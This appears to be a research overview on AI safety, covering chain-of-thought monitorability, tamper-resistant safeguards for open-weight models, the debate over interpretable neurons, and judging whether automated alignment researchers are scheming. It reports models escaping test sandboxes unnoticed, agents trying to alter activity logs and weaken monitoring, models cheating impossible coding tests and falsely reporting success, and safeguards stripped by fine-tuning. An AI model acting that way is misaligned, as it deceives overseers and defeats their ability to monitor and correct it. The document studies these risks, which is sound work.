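How much a decision relies on the claim also matters. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's risk report relied little on the reasoning text, so an error about the text did limited harm to the report's conclusions. OpenAI relied on it more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases (its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use) and says that OpenAI has so far relied partly on reading the chain of thought.

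### What later models may inherit

Engineers can correct the reward code quickly, and a company can eventually retire the affected models. But developers use older models' outputs to train newer ones, so a fault in an older model's reasoning may pass to its successors.

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, including their reasoning. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model that imitates these transcripts may also leave such content out of its own reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect influence of its kind that it knows of.

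The effects of an accident could spread the same way. If grading made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention something, and Anthropic trained a later model on Opus 4.6's transcripts, the later model could learn not to mention it either, even though its own reward code worked correctly. Scanning the later model's training for exposed reasoning would find nothing wrong. Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains models on the outputs of previous ones. It also worries more generally that problems will be hard to fix in future models when flawed models supply so much of their training.

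OpenAI found that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains, which is some evidence for the general mechanism. But this finding doesn't show how much any later model inherited from the accidental grading, and no published study appears to have measured that. If the grading had no effect on the original models, later models had nothing to inherit from it.

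Accidental grading may have mattered less than ordinary training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their thinking into the reasoning text than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but he doesn't think accidental grading was the main cause. Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which training does score, and habits learned there may carry over to the reasoning. Redwood Research warns companies against concentrating too much on accidental grading, because a company could eliminate it and still end up with uninformative reasoning.

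Some of the damage may be repairable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three kinds of test model whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in every case. The method does not use a monitor during training, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one.

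It is less clear that this would reverse an accident. The researchers knew they had degraded their test models and could measure the recovery, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't know whether anything needs restoring. The method also rewards reasoning that helps predict the output, so it may do little to make a model mention a goal that doesn't affect the task at hand.

The harm from relying on a false claim therefore depends on what a company does next. If OpenAI keeps monitoring GPT-5.4 Thinking and the monitor works a little worse than expected, replacing the model ends most of the problem. If several generations learn from the affected model's transcripts, the company would have to trace those models and perhaps retrain them. While the question is open, the company could leave those transcripts out of a new model's training, which may take little effort if good substitutes exist and would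 be much harder to do after training.

In their 2026 posts, Redwood Research's writers judged that the models of the time were not capable enough for their misalignment to cause a catastrophe directly. They worried more about the same kind of carelessness in the future. They expected such errors to become more likely as companies hand AI development to AI systems, which may focus on whatever their training checks and overlook problems like this one.

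### Whether reasoning text is still informative

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what their reasoning text contained, even when researchers asked them to. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text will find it hard to keep a plan out of it.

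In September, The Stack reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra described a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying and wrote that there was no good substitute for reading the chain of thought. In November, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. It based this on two proxies, which it called imperfect: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they do write.

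AISI reported a similar trend on December 2, 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. This weakens the argument that a model has to write down any complicated plan, although solving a mathematics problem is different from planning and carrying out sabotage.

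Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when AISI told them to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor saw only the model's actions, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning text, but does show what a company may miss if it stops reading the reasoning. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

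Reasoning that a model writes during a test may also be a poor guide to what it writes elsewhere, because the model may suspect or know that it is being observed. In 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

Reading models' reasoning still reveals some serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, and they described this openly in their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that METR found no evidence of agents successfully tampering with the reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

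Greater ability, ordinary reinforcement learning and training on older models' outputs could each explain part of this decline, and all were changing at once, so the decline doesn't show that the accidental grading did damage. But it makes the companies' original question harder to answer with newer models, because any small effect of the accidents would now be mixed with much larger changes. The best remaining evidence would come from comparing the affected models with copies trained without the error.

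## Two cases where one property is favourable and the other is not

A claim that is slow to test and hard to correct, such as OpenAI's conclusion about its models' reasoning, clearly calls for caution. The right course is less obvious when only one of the two properties is favourable. Researchers can test a safeguard on an open model within days, but once a developer has published the model, nobody can take it back. It took years for anyone to seriously challenge the belief that single neurons in a network mostly mix unrelated concepts, but the error mainly wasted researchers' time. People made the original claims in both cases, although AI agents have done some of the recent checking.

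### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer roll the model back, screen requests or ban people who misuse it. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but the copies on other people's computers will still work. Meta had this problem in 2023, when it gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model and somebody leaked them within about a week.

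The safeguards on a published model also have to be in the weights, which anyone with the file can change. If the developer later releases a safer version, people who want the dangerous one can keep it.

There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings directly, which they usually can't do with a commercial model such as Claude.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

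Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests. They may also try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. By 2024, researchers knew that a little tampering with an open model's weights could undo either safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives it. In the first version of the paper, released in August, they claimed that the safeguards held even after thousands of further training steps, each a small change to the weights, but in a later version they changed this to hundreds.

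In December of that year, Qi and colleagues re-evaluated TAR and one other method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The safeguards failed after small changes to the original tests. Qi and colleagues concluded that such defences are very hard to evaluate and that the results can easily make them look more durable than they are. They asked researchers to make narrower claims and specify which attacks each claim covers, but they didn't argue that a durable safeguard is impossible.

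Other researchers can quickly check the narrow claim that a safeguard survived a particular set of attacks. A developer about to publish a model needs the much broader claim that the safeguard will survive whatever people try afterwards. No number of failed attacks can prove this broader claim, because a single successful attack would disprove it.

Suppose each serious attempt to break a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A developer who makes 30 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing them all fail. If 1,000 outsiders then try, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and that person can share the altered model with everyone else. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from one another, but that is unlikely to help the developer.

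To keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of tampering, more than ten times what models withstood with safeguards added after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

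Filtering has limits too. The models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, for example through a search tool. The experiment also does not settle whether a much larger model could work out some of what the filter removed. A developer has to choose filtering before the longest and most expensive stage of training, so the method can't fix a finished model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) provides more evidence against unlearning. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A quiz may not reveal the difference, because a model that has lost a fact and one that merely fails to produce it can get the same low score. The difference matters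 a great deal once a model is published, because other people then have unlimited time to look for the hidden knowledge.

### Testing before publication

The re-evaluation came four months after the first TAR paper, which is a fast correction by scientific standards. But it would have come too late for a developer who had relied on the first paper and published a dangerous model in September.

Unlike in the earlier model of a single claim, losses from published weights don't stop when somebody finds the error. Finding it may help people prepare for misuse, but it doesn't remove the model from anyone's computer. A one-day test is therefore worth little if it starts the day after publication, while a month-long test could prevent the whole loss if the developer waits for it before publishing.

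In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss models for more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI assumed that somebody would try to misuse the models, so it made its own altered versions to see how capable they could become in biology and cybersecurity. It published the weights in August after concluding that even these versions fell short of its threshold for high capability in either area.

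This approach avoids the hardest question, because a safeguard doesn't need to last if the model isn't dangerous without it. The answer still depends on how thoroughly OpenAI tried, and people may later get more out of the same weights with better tools. The same answer will also become harder to give as open models improve. A developer whose unprotected model is dangerous has to show that the safeguard will hold, and such claims have a poor record.

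Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in the TAR safeguard that its developers had missed, so a developer has good reason to let outside testers work on the weights in a secure setting before releasing them. The developer should also decide in advance what result would stop the release. Unless people urgently need the model, a month's delay does little harm compared with a permanent mistake.

### How researchers came to distrust single neurons

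Interpretability researchers try to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines many incoming numbers into one output, called its activation. The neuron is active when this output is large. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could learn a lot about what a network was doing by listing its active neurons.

Early studies found many neurons that seemed to work this way, but also some exceptions. The best known was a neuron in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

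*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained tiny networks to store several features, such as "contains a car", in fewer dimensions. In one example, the network had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in different directions, which pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

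Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at full strength, reading its neighbour gives a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31. The network can filter out signals that weak with a threshold. Problems arise when several features are active together and their false signals combine. If each of the five is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together only 8% of the time, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Storing extra features this way is therefore worthwhile when most of them are rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text.

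The experiment showed that a network can benefit from superposition, but not how much of a large language model works that way. Still, many researchers took superposition to be the main reason neurons were hard to interpret, and concluded that they had to untangle a network before they could study it.

### Sparse autoencoders and their disappointing results

The main tool for untangling a network was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has many more features than the original has neurons, and tries to describe each set of activations using only a few of them. If x is the list of original activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features, training typically minimises:

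‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ makes the description simpler but less accurate. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Anthropic (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model, having concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. The following year, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, where the largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes how the interpretability company also trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3, labelled its features automatically and let users adjust them.

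The autoencoders' reconstructions lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that running a language model on an autoencoder's reconstruction of one layer usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers who studied several layers this way risked losing more.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had disappointed on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler tool trained on labelled examples, did better, including on kinds of data it had not seen. The team decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods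 can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead salmon.

This gave researchers a reason to look again at the neurons themselves, but it didn't show that the belief about neurons was wrong. The autoencoders might have struggled because networks are even more tangled than the autoencoders' inventors had assumed.

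### The challenge of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to establish the old view, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he attributes the messiness of InceptionV1's late layers to ordinary design flaws, made worse by weak research tools. With later improvements to the design, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Even the cat-and-car neuron simply responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

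Cammarata also reconsidered a 2019 example in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network was storing the car in a hidden combination for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of this kind of storage.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion in language models to neurons that acquire related meanings as they learn. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

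A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and definitions, so the difference doesn't show how much networks have changed. Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far researchers look into weak activations.

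Other teams have found related evidence. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations could be described about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Christian Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

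The change of viewpoint matters because a neuron always adds the same fixed pattern, scaled up or down, so one might expect a neuron with two unrelated functions to add both concepts every time it fires. Shone and Dunlap found both being added in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

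*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, tested whether descriptions of neurons lead to correct predictions. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote the descriptions. A separate model then used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would rule out most random passages. A harder test used the description to simulate a neuron's activity word by word. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

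### Replies from researchers who disagree

Several prominent researchers doubted that the new evidence changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

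Hilton could be right even if most neurons have one clear function. Understanding each neuron may not be enough to understand the network's behaviour, which depends on how the neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much these combinations matter and says some readers have taken the claims too far.

Other critics have questioned the measurements. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss for each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for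 each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. No person could read that many labels for each token, even if every label were perfect.

The Goodfire result also excludes part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many "experts", which are smaller networks, and to a shared expert that is always active. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert unchanged. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the part Goodfire measured.

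A 2.9% rise in loss is not obviously small either. Bushnaq's comparison with computing power gives a sense of scale. If the model's original loss was 2.0, the formula DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model equates the rise with training on about a third of the computing power. This is a rough calculation with an assumed starting point. The equivalent reduction in computing power is still much smaller than Bushnaq estimated for a sparse autoencoder at a single layer, even though Goodfire switched off neurons throughout the model.

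Part of the old view may also hold for the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there but not in the neurons, arguing that the channel needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

Evidence from several teams makes it likely that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers believed in 2023. It doesn't yet establish the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test. The larger hope, that people will soon understand whole networks, has much less support.

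### What the mistake cost

If the old belief was wrong, researchers spent several years building tools for a problem smaller than they thought. Goodfire and Anthropic both trained large autoencoders, and many other groups studied how to improve them. Some of this work may still be useful. For instance, Goodfire's tool for Llama 3 labelled features automatically and traced their effects on the model's output, and Goodfire's 2026 study uses similar techniques on neurons.

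Correcting the mistake is fairly simple. Researchers can stop using an autoencoder without changing the model it describes, and they can still study the original neurons. They can't get the years back, and a better understanding of networks might have helped with other safety work. But the belief by itself didn't cause an accident or commit anyone to keep using the tools.

Each experiment may take only hours or days, but researchers disagree about what counts as one concept, and no single experiment can show how a whole network works. These difficulties caused much of the delay, but some of it might have been avoidable. If the 2019 example was as important as Cammarata says, somebody could have checked much earlier whether any later neuron took the supposed hidden combination as input.

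Mistakes of this kind are easy to correct, so research on sparse autoencoders didn't need to wait until everyone agreed about neurons. The same is true of the new view, since a laboratory can move some of its researchers to neurons now and move them back if the results are poor. It would be wise to continue some work on both approaches, so that the whole field doesn't follow one mistaken belief.

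### When the claim stops being cheap

The consequences of an error change when somebody uses an interpretability tool to make a safety decision, as has begun to happen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't mention this.

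The tool reads the residual stream, so it doesn't depend on whether single neurons have clear meanings. It carries a similar risk of plausible but false explanations, because its training rewards sentences that let a second model reconstruct the activity, even if they are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. A company that checks its findings this way is much less exposed to a mistaken theory of how networks represent concepts.

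Anthropic expects to depend more on such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that as models improve, their written reasoning may reveal less. Companies would then need other ways to catch misbehaviour, and mistakes about a model's internal workings would matter more.

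A description good enough for research may not be good enough for safety. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. If 2% to 4% of those remain unexplained, that leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, any of which might matter in a rare situation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the original purposes of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Labels based on a neuron's response to ordinary text may miss those situations.

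Attempts to control a model can also go wrong if they rest on too simple a theory. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the related idea that each direction in a network's activity corresponds to one concept. Hewitt found one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each produced a different task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt advises people who work on safety to rely on thorough tests of an intervention's effects.

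The table applies one claim, "these neurons show what the model knows", to three decisions. The examples are invented.

| Decision | Result of an error | How far people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A research team builds its next tool around neurons | Months of wasted work | The team can return to another method, but loses the time |
| A company uses neurons to monitor a model on its own servers, alongside other monitors | The company may miss some misbehaviour | It can replace the monitor, but not undo harm that has already happened |
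| A developer publishes a model because its neurons show no hazardous knowledge | People may find the knowledge and misuse it | Nobody can recall the weights |

Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning comes close to the last row, because they used neurons to check whether hazardous knowledge was still in a model. They found that it usually was. A developer who postponed publishing the weights because of this finding would lose some time if it were wrong. If the same method had found no trace of the knowledge, and the developer had published the weights for that reason, an error about what the neurons represent would have become permanent.

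## Judging whether the next AI researcher is safe to use

A laboratory that uses AI agents for alignment research will eventually want to replace them with a more capable model. Someone then has to judge whether the new model is scheming. A mistake may be permanent, as with published weights, so the judgment has to be right before anyone acts on it. But it is also much harder to test than a safeguard, because a scheming model would try to pass any test. And much of the evidence will come from the older model's research.

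### What the assessment has to show

Bowkis and colleagues sketch a programme in which each model, "Agent N", works with people on the safety of its successor, "Agent N+1". This work produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is high enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report, one person's judgement or even a survey of research staff, like the one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6.

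A low estimate of the risk is useful only if it is calibrated. If a laboratory gives each of a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming and its estimates are calibrated, about one of those models should be scheming. No laboratory will make a hundred such decisions and learn which models were scheming, so nobody can check its calibration the way people check a weather forecaster's.

A model that isn't scheming can still be unsafe to use as a researcher. Bowkis and colleagues' definition of scheming leaves out isolated misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding test. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment therefore also needs to estimate the chance that people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

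The programme could fail because a scheming early agent sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, but then the laboratory knows this and can hold back. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and concentrate on honest research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors. In that case the laboratory deploys a dangerous model believing it is safe.

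### Tests that are too dangerous to run

The most direct way to find out whether a powerful model would seize control is to give it the opportunity. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify" and compares them to drug trials. Giving patients a new drug shows directly whether it works, but if the drug is lethal, the test kills them. Petri dish experiments are safe, but their results may not hold in people. Many fields have to trade off how direct a test is against how safe it is.

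Research on making AI more capable faces a milder form of the same trade-off. A company that wants its agents to do profitable work can gradually move from testing them on indirect measures to using them in real business, taking on more financial and legal risk. Even vague tasks, such as writing a good document about company culture, eventually affect something the company can measure. Good research ideas should likewise eventually raise benchmark scores. The resulting AI may still be dangerous, but getting the feedback isn't what makes it dangerous.

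Alignment may have nothing comparable between the safe tests and the catastrophic one. Researchers can't deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch what happens and then adjust its training. Rewarding agents for research that looks good to people is safe, but it may mostly teach them to produce research that looks good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay went further, arguing that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate because it can ultimately be judged by measures such as revenue or chip production, and people who fail at it can try again. If so, no amount of effort on automating alignment would remove the difference.

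Researchers can safely test alignment methods on models weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. These tests give fairly direct evidence about those models. But frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, lists whether the same method will keep working on a smarter model among the questions that are hard to turn into a number that agents could work to improve. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give the result from the weaker model.

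This also limits what a laboratory can gain by waiting. If every available test is indirect, six more months of the same tests will leave the laboratory about as uncertain as before, so it would do better to spend that time looking for a new kind of test.

### How errors get into single findings

Since nobody can measure scheming directly, agents and people study proxies and then judge what the results imply. An agent might measure honesty in a small model correctly, with sound code and careful statistics, and then wrongly conclude that a much larger model will be honest too. Re-running the experiment won't reveal this mistake, because the reviewer will get the same numbers.

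Current models already make errors on hard tasks that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite company evaluations of two models from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch a false report like this by running the program, but they have no equivalent way to check a judgement about what an experiment means.

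Human researchers make bad judgements too, but science has usually recovered because later experiments exposed them. Recovery is quicker in physics, where hypotheses are relatively easy to test, than in psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think automated alignment research will do worse than human research, partly because training on human approval leaves in the errors that people miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name. A reviewer might catch that, but models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a model could also recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would check.

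Agents have tried to raise their scores on measures that people designed, such as the performance gap recovered. Later, agents may devise their own measures of alignment. If an agent designs a flawed measure and other agents spend months improving their scores on it, the flaw will affect all of their results. Some arguments about very capable systems may also rest on concepts that people can't follow, and reviewers will be tempted to hurry because there will be so much work to check.

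Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research after people have reviewed it, and they support this with arguments rather than measurements. Automated work is also easier to review in some ways. A laboratory can keep a complete record of what an agent did, which it rarely has for a person, and can ask unrelated agents to repeat an experiment from scratch. These advantages help more with mistakes in carrying out an experiment than with mistakes in interpreting it.

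### Ten good papers and one bad assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. The invented numbers below show how much this shared reliance can matter.

Suppose that before reading any papers, a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. The odds are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, so each favourable result halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

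0.25/1,024 ≈ 0.00024

That is a probability of about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,000.

Now suppose all ten tests assume that the model can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model recognises every test and passes all ten, so the results show nothing. A scheming model could therefore pass in two ways. The assumption may be true and the model lucky ten times (0.9/1,024), or the assumption may be false (0.1). The odds become:

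0.25 × (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 0.025

The probability of scheming is now about 2.5%, a hundred times the earlier figure. Averaging the two cases, with a 90% weight on 0.02% and a 10% weight on 20%, would give 2%. The correct figure is a little higher because ten passes in a row are slightly more likely if the tests don't work, which raises the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to about 12%.

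| Evidence | Probability that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| No papers | 20% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| Ten papers that share the assumption | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers that share the assumption | 2.4% |
| Two groups of five papers, each group with its own assumption | 0.4% |
| Ten papers that share the assumption, which then passes a good test of its own | 0.3% |

Ninety more papers of the same kind lower the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. Splitting the original ten between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being false, lowers it about sixfold. Testing the assumption helps even more. The last row is based on a test that a true assumption always passes and a false one passes 10% of the time. If the assumption failed that test, the laboratory's risk would return to 20%, which would also be worth knowing.

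Careful review of the individual papers would miss the problem. Ten reviewers could each judge one paper correctly and approve it, and the laboratory would still be overconfident if it multiplied the results together. With this prior, no number of similar papers can bring the risk below 1% unless the chance that the assumption is false is under about 4%.

The example is simpler than real life because the laboratory knows what the papers have in common and can quantify it. Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways papers can be connected. Agents built from the same weights or trained against the same reward model tend to make the same mistakes, human reviewers share biases, and researchers borrow one another's methods and concepts.

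Comparing papers two at a time can miss some connections, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when every pair looks unrelated. For example, if you toss two coins and note whether they match, knowing any one of the three facts (the first coin, the second coin, the match) tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing any two tells you the third.

Connections can also appear suddenly. Suppose many papers rule out gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. If a new model learns to do this, none of those papers' conclusions will hold for that model, even though they were all correct about earlier ones. Evidence from monitoring models is already becoming less reliable in a similar way, since AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

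Mortgage pricing before 2008 is a cautionary example. Analysts estimated how often bundled loans would fail together using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Their mathematics was sound for that period, but when prices fell, loans that had looked unrelated failed at the same time. More data from the same years would not have helped them predict this.

There are partial remedies. Engineers who write safety cases can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, and use it to calculate the combined probability. This accounts only for the dependencies somebody has thought of. A laboratory could also base its assessment on a few key papers, whose dependencies are easier to trace, but if an agent picks the papers, the laboratory is trusting the agent's judgement about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense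 a large body of research into a handful of new papers that people could read properly. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed papers, and its success would show how much they had kept.

### The case that testable work can rescue the rest

Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one accurate judgement, but he is still fairly hopeful. Laboratories first need agents about as good as the best human alignment researchers, so they don't have to start by judging the work of a superintelligence. He suspects that building those agents will take a lot of ordinary experimental work and no major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. The agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate everything else.

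Part of his case rests on the difference between checking a piece of work and checking whoever produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. When people can't fully check a research paper, they can study the agent that wrote it by observing its behavior in many situations and examining its internal workings.

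Many of these experiments are possible now. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to recover the results with the model's help. The physicists can't judge string theory well, but the experimenters know the answers. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether a debate between two AI systems helps people find them. Or they could train a model only on the easiest level of physics problems, see how well it does on a second level that people can still mark, and use that to predict its performance on a third level that they can't.

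Bowkis and colleagues propose many of the same experiments. In one, a team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with the help of agents. This would give a laboratory its first real figures for how often its reviewers miss this kind of mistake.

They disagree with Carlsmith about how much success would prove. People may train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it also learns to design a test that reveals dishonesty. It won't learn this if the existing tests don't measure honesty, and nobody can check directly. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones has a similar limit. Someone still has to judge how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and existing methods such as debate have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and connected.

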